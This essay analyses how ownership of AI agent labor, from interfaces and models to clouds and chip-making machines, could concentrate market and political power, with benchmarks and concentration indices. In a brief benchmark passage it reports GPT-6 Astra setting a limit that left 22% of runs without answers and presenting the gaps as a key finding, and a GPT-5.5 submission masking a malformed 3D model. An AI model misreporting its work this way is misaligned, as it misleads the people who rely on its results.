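# Concentrated ownership of AI agent labor and the power it could give firms and states

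## What delegated agent work is and what it passes through

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools and little supervision. An agent asked to book a trip searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and returns with a booking, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Delegated agent work is work that a person, firm or government hands to such software instead of doing it themselves or hiring someone. The principal is the person or organisation the agent should act for. All of this work runs on models, connections, data centres and chips that somebody owns. If agents come to do much of the world's work, those owners may gain considerable power over the firms, workers and governments that rely on them.

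The line between chatbot and agent is blurry. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to plan actions, coordinate other agents and act on outside systems. But it uses "AI agent" for both, so some of its statistics include ordinary chat. Since early 2026, agents in the narrower sense have been part of everyday office and programming tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read, change and run code on a programmer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Cowork sorts files, extracts data from documents and prepares reports. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling out online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software.

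A principal who delegates work to an agent makes fewer of the choices than someone using an ordinary program. A spreadsheet user chooses every formula, while a principal states a result and a limit, such as a date and a price, and leaves the remaining choices to the agent and the systems it runs on.

### One order, layer by layer

Suppose a bakery with a dozen staff needs 5,000 printed cake boxes by the end of the month. The owner asks an agent to find a supplier, place the order and pay no more than €900. The job passes through eight layers: an interface, orchestration software, a model, tools, protocols, identity and payment systems, a cloud, and chips.

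The owner types the request into the interface, which may be a web page or phone app from the agent's developer or may be built into software the bakery already uses. Microsoft puts Copilot in its office software, Google puts Gemini in Workspace, and Meta puts Meta AI in WhatsApp. The developer often keeps a history of past requests, so the agent may already have the delivery address and the usual box size.

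Behind the interface, orchestration software (also called a scaffold) sends the model the request and a list of available tools. It runs each step the model proposes, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

The model does the reading, comparing and writing. The Autorité de la concurrence describes three ways an agent's developer can get one. The developer can train its own. It can pay by use for another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Or it can run an open-weight model, whose maker has published the trained parameters, on machines it chooses. The regulator judges that the API route creates the strongest dependence on a supplier, while open-weight models require more in-house technical skill.

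A model on its own only produces output such as text, and tools turn that output into action. For the cake boxes, a search tool returns a list of packaging firms, a browser opens their price lists, and a link to the bookkeeping program shows what the bakery paid last time. If a supplier's site has no interface for software, the agent can use the page as a person would, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. This is slow, but faster than it used to be. In simulations that OpenAI ran on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

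Protocols, the shared technical rules by which programs exchange requests, make much of that clicking unnecessary. Five come up repeatedly:

- **MCP (Model Context Protocol)** connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic started it. A software maker builds one MCP server, a program that lists what an agent may look up or do, and any compatible agent can then use it. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active servers at the end of 2025.
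- **A2A (Agent2Agent)**, from Google, lets agents communicate with each other. The bakery's agent could use it to ask a box maker's sales agent for a quote.
- **ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol)** connects agents to shops. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched it in September 2025. A merchant applies to take part, then submits its catalogue in regular data feeds.
- **UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol)** does a similar job by another route: the merchant posts a file on its own site that declares its services and accepted means of payment, and agents read the file. Google launched it in January 2026 with a coalition that includes Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe.
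- **AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol)**, also from Google, handles the payment. UCP uses both AP2 and A2A.

MCP, ACP and UCP are open source, which leaves open who decides what goes into the next version.

Before the box maker ships anything, it needs to know that the agent really acts for the bakery, that the owner has allowed the purchase, and that the money will arrive. Identity and payment systems check this through logins, card networks, banks and perhaps a spending limit set by the owner. This layer is probably the least finished. In July 2026 France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, knew of no company whose agent could complete a whole purchase without the shopper stepping in. Agents recommended a product, then sent the buyer to the merchant's site to confirm and pay. American Express had begun to introduce tools for complete agent purchases in the United States.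 In September OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Many shops are not ready for purchases by agents. The French regulator cites an estimate that agents could reliably recommend a product from fewer than 1% of web pages in France, though the estimate comes from Mirakl, which sells a remedy for the problem.

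The interface, the orchestration software, the protocols, and the identity and payment systems together make up the routing layer, which determines which agent, tool or seller gets a piece of work. Forty firms may be able to print the boxes, but the owner may see only two of those firms, selected by rules somewhere in the routing layer.

Each step of the job also uses computing power for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference usually takes place in a cloud, a set of data centres whose owner rents out computers by use. Amazon's cloud, for instance, offers Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock. The computers contain specialised chips, many of them from Nvidia. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that because inference costs money with every request, total spending on it can far exceed what the developer spent on training, and that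 tasks with many steps raise it further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, as $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

The bakery sees one screen and perhaps one monthly bill. The service may involve eight companies or far fewer, since Google alone has a product at every layer.

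### Agents as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Owning such a technology matters more than owning, say, a better loom, because many other activities come to depend on it.

The argument for calling agents a general-purpose technology starts with their breadth. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not learn the new skills those workers went on to learn. AI developers are trying to build general cognitive ability, so an AI that could do all of today's remote work could, on this argument, also take on many new jobs as they appeared. Nobody has built such a system yet, but the other two marks of a general-purpose technology, rapid improvement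 and the inventions it leads to, are easier to observe. Agents are improving very quickly, and they have already prompted inventions that make no sense without them, including the payment protocols. They also contribute to inventions directly. Anthropic credits its 5.2 models with designing three working electronic devices from scratch and helping its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

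It is still uncertain whether agents will be used across most of the economy. Forecasts of the economic effect generally cover AI as a whole. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whom the Autorité de la concurrence cites, project that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, which would be large for any single technology. Their projection does not estimate how much of the gain would come through agents.

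### How much work agents do now

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

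An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge, by majority vote, whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues found in October 2025 that the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many failures were mundane, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

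Better models account for only part of the rise. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when its orchestration software had it use a command line, and 0.8% when it had to operate a graphical desktop. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours a project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back. The testers capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The $150 cap is not far below the median human price of $200, so the saving may be modest on smaller jobs.

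Checking the work takes effort too. When the same researchers replaced the human evaluators with an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans. One GPT-5.5 submission included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed and had no textures. Evaluators could see this by opening the 3D file. A client without the software, or without a professional's version for comparison, might well have paid for the work.

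The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork, so its 41.3% is not the share of all paid work, or even of all remote work, that agents can do. It leaves out physical labor, jobs that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. It also counts projects rather than their dollar value. Manus's 2.5% of projects in 2025 came to $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2% of the value.

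Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a test closer to ordinary employment, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and a single attempt without human help. Graders used the same criteria they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing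 answers as a key finding.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a narrow sample and weak evidence about offices with more routine work. Epoch itself now partly automates basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

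Both tests measure what agents can do, but there is less evidence of how much work people give them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). The number of accounts doesn't show how many tasks people gave the agent or whether they kept using it. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its more expensive plans and didn't open them to $20-a-month subscribers until December 2, according to Fortune. French data show that the share of people using AI services grew fivefold between July 2024 and April 2026, but this includes people who only chat. French online shops still get less than 5% of their traffic from AI services, though the Autorité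 de la concurrence thinks that share could approach 25% by 2030.

None of these numbers measures hours or wages, so they cannot show what share of all paid work agents do. Agents are also hardly used for a great deal of paid work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. The bakery could delegate its ordering, invoices and staff rota and still pay most of its wages for baking and serving customers.

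## Ownership, control and power, and the argument that links them

The bakery owns its ovens outright but almost nothing that its agent's work passes through, and the companies that do own those parts may own them in different senses. "Owning agent labor" can mean having legal title to the model weights (the trained parameters) and the machines that run them, or having a claim on the income. It can also mean holding residual control rights (the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open), or the day-to-day right to give the agents orders. Different people often hold these rights, so "a few companies own the world's agents" can be true in one sense and false in another.

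### What an owner can decide

Title and income are fairly easy to trace through contracts and company accounts. Residual control is harder to see and probably matters most for power. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that a contract covering everything costs too much to write. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants more. The contract doesn't provide for a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. On this view, owning an asset means holding every right over it except those the owner has signed away or those taken by force, for example by a government.

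The bakery's contract with its agent's developer might fix a monthly price. If the contract doesn't cover which suppliers' catalogues the agent reads, or what happens when the developer retires a model the bakery has built its routines around, the developer decides both.

Gaps in a contract do the most harm when a customer has already adapted to one supplier. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant's owner wants coal with less ash, which costs more to produce and isn't covered by the contract. The mine's owner can charge a great deal for the change because hauling coal from elsewhere is expensive. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owner could have avoided it by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. A firm that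 uses AI agents can likewise keep its software compatible with several models, at some expense.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from using it. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon. The tycoon is the only possible customer, and the chef can cook the cuisine only on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later strike a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and tycoon can hire another skipper, so they split the 240 between themselves and the chef gets 120, enough to cover the cost.

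Agents raise this problem when they log in to their users' accounts. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person's agent may do what that person may already do by hand, for example on a supplier marketplace. The bakery, now in the chef's position, spends €100 of staff time setting up an agent to reorder through the marketplace, for a gain of €240. If the marketplace can block agents at will, the gain is split three ways between the bakery, the marketplace and the agent's developer, so the bakery gets €80 and loses money. If the bakery has a protected right to use an agent, it bargains only with the developer and gets €120.

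But the marketplace may have good reasons to refuse, because agents can overload its system or expose other people's data, and their developers don't bear all of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour protecting only agents that meet checkable requirements, including explicit permission from the user, limits on the rate of requests and a way to withdraw access.

Property-rights theory was built for firms that employ people. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) starts from the point that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so an employer influences workers indirectly, through the physical assets they need. Hart adds that buying a coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, since she could demand a huge raise to change the coal it produces. The owner of an AI agent faces no such demand from the agent, and a company can buy, copy and switch off the model that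 does the work. The theory therefore implies that owners have firmer control over agents than over employees, provided the agents do what the owner wants and the engineers who maintain them stay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use the same theory to argue that AI favours centralised control.

The engineers could be a serious obstacle. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, recall what happened when investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to curb the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors still owned the firm, but it had lost much of what made it valuable. Rajan and Zingales trace power to any scarce resource that production depends on, including skills and ideas. *Power in a Theory of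 the Firm* (1998) likewise treats control of access to a critical resource as a source of power separate from ownership. The operator of a routing system may have this kind of power, because it can control access to customers without owning any models.

An agent's day-to-day orders can also come from parties other than its legal owner. The bakery tells its agent what to buy, but it isn't the only one giving instructions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an agent's objectives emerge from its training, standing instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes the mix. The paper proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. The owners would hold title and could be liable for harm they could reasonably have averted, while AI managers would make contracts and give orders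 to other agents.

### Four kinds of power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Control of agent labor could bring four kinds of power. Market power is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make that unprofitable. The power to exclude is the ability to refuse people access to something they need. Political influence is the ability to shape what governments do, through lobbying or by supplying something a government can't do without. Coercive power comes from force or the threat of it, as in arrest, seizure or military attack.

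*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses a different list, with five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Stead and Hobbs also treat control over what people know and believe as a separate kind. An agent that reads the news for millions of people could give its owner that control, but most of the effects would fall under the other headings. A supplier that the agent leaves out of its results loses access to customers, and slanted political news gives the agent's owner political influence.

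Having one kind of power doesn't guarantee the others. A LessWrong forum post, *Extreme power concentration*, borrows the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources, and notes that a powerful FBI bureaucrat may struggle to become rich or famous. But people also convert one kind of power into another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on two accounts of how this happens. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with market power has the means and a good reason to seek political power, and that the two kinds of power then strengthen each other.

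### Cases where ownership and power come apart

Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented cloud servers. The group has its own copy of the weights, directs the model and keeps any savings. The cloud company owns the machines and can cut off the group's access. The company's power over the group depends on how quickly the group could switch providers. It has very little if four other clouds could run the same files within days, but a lot if chips are scarce everywhere.

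Rajan and Zingales describe a similar change in ordinary industry. In their account, easier access to finance let managers leave a company and replicate its plant, so owning the plant gave less power. Publishing a model's weights makes the model easy to replicate, but not the chips it runs on. As *Extreme power concentration* points out, running even open-weight models at scale still depends on a small group of hardware and cloud suppliers.

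Suppose 80% of people use one company's agent, but any of them could switch in a minute and lose nothing. The company's market share suggests a near-monopoly, yet it can't raise prices much. A concentration index calculated from market shares would be the same if those users couldn't switch. A box maker that sells through the agent can't leave while most of its customers use it, so it has to accept the company's terms for ranking and payment. The company may therefore have little power over its users but a great deal over the firms that sell to them. Switching may also become harder for users once the agent holds several years of order history and permissions that a rival's agent would have to rebuild.

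One person can control a widely held company. Suppose a founder has 10% of the shares, with ten votes each, and the public has the other 90%, with one vote each. The founder gets 10% of the dividends and about 53% of the votes. Hart treats votes as residual control rights, which protect investors against everything that a financial contract can't foresee. Public investors in this company get most of the dividends but very little of that protection. Millions of pension savers could share in the profits from agent labor while one person decides how the company uses its model weights.

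A government with no weights, chips or shares may still be able to order a data centre to shut down. This is consistent with Grossman and Hart's definition, under which an owner's rights don't include those that a government has taken by force. But an order to stop work can't make an agent plan a military operation. To direct the work, a government needs the company's cooperation, a law that compels it, or the weights themselves. Stead and Hobbs list seizure through policy, force or coercion among the ways someone could gain control of AI almost instantly, and they call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

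### Many owners or one

In one hypothetical world, ten thousand companies own agents of roughly equal quality, but every agent has to use the same routing system to find sellers, prove whom it acts for and make payments. In another, one company owns every agent but has a legal duty, known as common carriage, to serve everyone on equal terms.

Ownership of the agents is spread across ten thousand owners, but the bakery can find the forty firms that could print its boxes only through one company's routing system. That company can take a share of every order, favour its own printing business, or cut off an agent owner who complains. The agent owners compete for the bakery's fees, but none of them can offer it a way around the routing system.

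The single owner gives the bakery and the printers the same terms, but it still decides whatever the rule leaves open, which may include the price (which can be high for everyone), the pace of improvement and the data it keeps. The owner also has a whole industry's profits to spend on lobbying. A government that wanted to control all agent work would need to pressure only one company. The rule has little effect unless a regulator can tell when the owner breaks it.

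Most firms would probably be better off with the single owner as long as the rule works, but if it fails, they have no other supplier. In the world with ten thousand owners, working agents already exist, and their owners could in principle agree on a second routing system. That would be slow, because nobody wants to join a system that few sellers use, but it should be easier than building a rival agent industry from nothing.

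### The argument

The case for expecting agent labor to concentrate power has four premises:

1. Agents come to do much of the work that firms, governments and armies depend on.
2. A few owners control a layer that this work cannot go around.
3. Those owners can turn that control into power over the people and institutions that depend on it.
4. Rivals, law and the need for human cooperation do not restore the balance in time.

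If all four are true, a few firms or states gain outsized power, meaning that they can get their way against large numbers of firms, workers or governments on matters that a supplier or a foreign state would not normally decide. "Owners" here means whoever has the residual control rights, even if others have title or take most of the income. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, which gives some indication of how far firms are from that position.

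Evidence for one premise is not evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point about the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, noting that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument as a whole can also be less likely than it seems, even when each premise is likely. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, and power could still concentrate by another route.

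### What would show each premise to be false

The claim that others come to depend on agents rests less on how much work agents do than on how quickly people could take it back. A practical test is what would stop if the agents stopped for a week. If firms, ministries and armed forces could get by with overtime and some delays, the claim would be false even if agents handled half of their tasks. Most organisations would probably get by today, since agents still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. That might remain true if progress stalled, or if, as 80,000 Hours suggests, fear that AI systems won't reliably pursue their users' goals held back deployment.

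To refute the claim that at least one layer is unavoidable, someone would have to show a practical way around every layer. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes two possible outcomes. Dominant firms could use their own data to build better agents, attract more users and so collect more data. Or capable agents could become widely available and inference cheaper, letting startups run operations that used to need many staff. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration across the layers on one index and finds that it increases further upstream from the models. Even a competitive market for agents would not refute the claim if all the agents needed chips from one or two suppliers.

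Control of a bottleneck might also bring its owner good profits but little power. An owner that cuts off a customer loses that customer's payments, so the threat is weak when the owner needs the customer as much as the customer needs the owner. Hirschman's argument is about asymmetric dependence, and property-rights theory applies only where contracts leave some decisions unsettled. The claim that control turns into power would be false if dependent firms and governments routinely refused demands that went beyond price without losing service, or if long-term contracts covered most of the decisions that mattered to them.

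The last premise is that three checks all fail, so one working check would refute it. A rival could offer a comparable service, a court or regulator could force the owner to change its conduct, or the people whose help the owner needs could refuse. *Extreme power concentration* cites past refusals by soldiers who disobeyed and officials who stalled, and argues that loyal agents would remove the need for such people. 80,000 Hours, though worried overall, accepts that the ordinary regulatory response might be enough, because voters, the media and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration. "In time" has to mean before the owner can disable the check, for instance by buying the rival or getting the law changed, so a court victory ten years later, when the rival has closed, would not count against the premise.

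### Stronger and weaker conclusions

Some writers defend a much stronger conclusion. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as a situation in which AI lets a small group severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The four premises don't establish this conclusion, because a firm could have outsized power for eight years and then lose it.

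Even if the argument fails, a weaker conclusion could still hold. If control of a bottleneck brings market power and the power to exclude but no political influence, the result is an expensive and unfair market for agent work. That would be serious for the box makers, but it is a familiar problem for competition authorities. If rivals catch up only after several years, outsized power exists but keeps changing hands. If governments can override every owner within their borders, firms may gain little lasting power while a few states gain a lot, both over their own citizens and over countries that rely on foreign agents.

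The weakest version of the argument does not depend on a bottleneck. Agents could replace enough paid work to shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and *Extreme power concentration* argues that this would happen whether AI developers, chip makers or the businesses that use agents kept the gains. Competition among thousands of agent owners would not prevent this shift. No single firm would have outsized power, but people who live on wages would have less bargaining power.

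## How concentrated each layer is today

The argument needs at least one layer that agent work can't go around, and market shares are the usual place to start looking for one. Competition authorities summarise them with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score is 5,200, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 5,200 corresponds to slightly fewer than two. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, or between five and six equal-sized firms. Before 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

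### From models to chip-making machines

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu scores much of the supply chain on this scale as of July 2026. The scores rise steeply from models towards the machines that make chips.

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (top firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 | OpenRouter |
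| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 | Research on the chip supply chain |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. Packaging joins the memory and processor into a working chip. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Further upstream, for several minerals, a single country dominates refining, which mainly affects what states can do.

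Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names and assumes the rest of the market is split among many tiny firms. The scores are therefore minimums, but the true score is sometimes only slightly higher. If one rival did all the packaging that TSMC doesn't, the index would be 8,200 instead of 8,100.

He also grades his data in four tiers. "Measured" figures come from a primary count or an official statistic, "derived" figures from calculations on measured components, and "modeled" figures from documented estimates with stated assumptions. A "proxy" substitutes for something he couldn't observe. He uses proxies for both model usage and cloud. The cloud score uses shares of revenue instead of shares of installed computers. Several chip figures are estimates by analysts or trade trackers and change from quarter to quarter.

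Errors of a few points wouldn't change the overall pattern. If TSMC had 75% of advanced packaging instead of 90%, the index would still be at least 5,625. The score for models is much less certain, because another widely quoted figure implies a very different level of concentration.

### Two answers for the model layer

OpenRouter lets software developers use models from many companies over one connection. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of usage, and every other provider had less than 16%. On July 17, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May.

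If three firms share 84% of a market, the index is at least 3 × 28² = 2,352, which is its value when each firm has 28%. That is twice Akimitsu's score. On OpenRouter, the three largest providers together had less than 51%. Shares are unlikely to move that far in two months, so the two sources must be measuring different markets.

The French regulator took its figure from an article on the news site 01net, which reported data from the market-research company Sensor Tower. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, gives the breakdown: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and around 10.3% for Claude. The squares of those shares add up to 3,026. Even if one firm held the remaining 15.6%, the index would be only 3,270, so this market is about as concentrated as one with three equal firms.

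But this is a market for AI assistants, and the shares are based on numbers of users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures "True Audience", meaning unique users across mobile apps and the web. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* explains that the company counts a person once if they use the same service on a phone and a laptop. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which presumably counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice.

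In these data, a person who asks for one recipe a month counts as much as an accountant who hands over a week's bookkeeping every Friday. When apps are ranked by time spent instead, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaces Anthropic in the top three. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower. Time spent isn't a good measure of delegation either, because an agent that works overnight adds almost no screen time.

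OpenRouter's data have the opposite problem, because they leave out anyone who uses the ChatGPT app or buys directly from OpenAI, and the service attracts developers who want to switch between models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity there in July, yet Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) found that in-house developers at large companies hardly used such models, although start-ups liked them. OpenRouter's advantage for studying agents is that it measures tokens. The French regulator cites research suggesting that agent tasks can consume up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones, so counting tokens gives agents far more weight than counting people does.

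### What businesses pay for

Spending by firms is probably a better measure of delegated work than either of these. Brookings cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40% at the end of 2025, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, which implies an index of at least 2,770. Menlo's survey of 150 technical decision-makers that summer had put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%, which implies an index of at most about 2,300. If the two are comparable, the market became more concentrated within months, and Anthropic, which had already overtaken OpenAI, widened its lead.

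Menlo has a financial interest in which company leads because it has invested substantially in Anthropic, as reported in TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). A survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56% of large companies' spending. That share alone adds 3,136 to the index. The two firms disagree about who leads, but the market is well above the 1,800 threshold by either firm's figures.

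Among business customers of the expense-management company Ramp, which has records of actual payments, nearly 44% paid Anthropic and nearly 40% paid OpenAI in July 2026, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. Many firms buy from both companies, so these figures are not market shares and can both rise at once. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier.

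A count of paying firms also may not show where most of the money goes. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the 1% of US businesses that spend most heavily on AI spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, over 600 times as much as the typical company. One provider could win most of those accounts without much change in Ramp's percentages, which also leave out many large enterprises.

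### Which market delegated work belongs to

A concentration index is a useful guide to power only if the market is defined to include the products buyers would accept as substitutes and no others. Changing the definition can reverse a finding. Many studies report rising concentration across the US economy, but Akimitsu cites work by Benkard and colleagues showing that the median index fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrowly defined product markets.

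For delegated work, the boundary of the market depends on the task. The bakery can't replace its invoicing agent with one that edits video, but it could go back to a part-time bookkeeper. Human labor therefore belongs in the market as long as people with the skill are available at a tolerable price, and a market that looks concentrated among agents may not be very concentrated once those people are included. If they retire or retrain for other work, the market narrows and can become more concentrated, even though no agent company has gained a customer from another.

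Programming is the best-documented market for agent work. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code have roughly equal shares and together hold more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, according to CB Insights figures cited by Brookings. If they split 70% equally, they contribute about 1,630 to the index, just under the US line. But Anthropic makes Claude Code, and Cursor runs largely on Anthropic's models. If Cursor ran on them entirely, Anthropic would supply the model for almost 47% of the market, and that share alone would contribute nearly 2,180. The market would then be highly concentrated by model, even if it is only moderately concentrated by tool.

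Nobody publishes the data needed to measure how concentrated delegated work is. For each paid task, the data would have to show what the agent did, how long it worked without a person, what the principal paid, and which companies supplied the interface, the model and the cloud. Researchers could then calculate a concentration index for each layer and each kind of task, weighted by spending. They would also need to know what buyers did when a supplier raised its price or withdrew a model, and whether those who stayed with the supplier chose to. Even ordinary market shares are hard to find in AI, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes.

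Ramp's data partly indicate how much current AI spending is for delegated work. Businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, whereas agents working around the clock would spread it evenly over the week. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI use. The pattern is evidence against large numbers of agents running unattended, but it is weaker evidence against delegation, because an employee who hands ten tasks to an agent on a Tuesday also produces weekday tokens.

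### Who owns the computers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 25% and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. If the other four American companies had equal shares, the concentration index would be at least 1,150, almost the same as Akimitsu's score for models.

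The estimates also cast doubt on Akimitsu's claim that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do the computing. Google's own chips have a capacity equal to almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, nearly a fifth of the world total of around 20 million, so no single supplier can have 86%. Akimitsu's figure may cover only chips that companies sell to each other.

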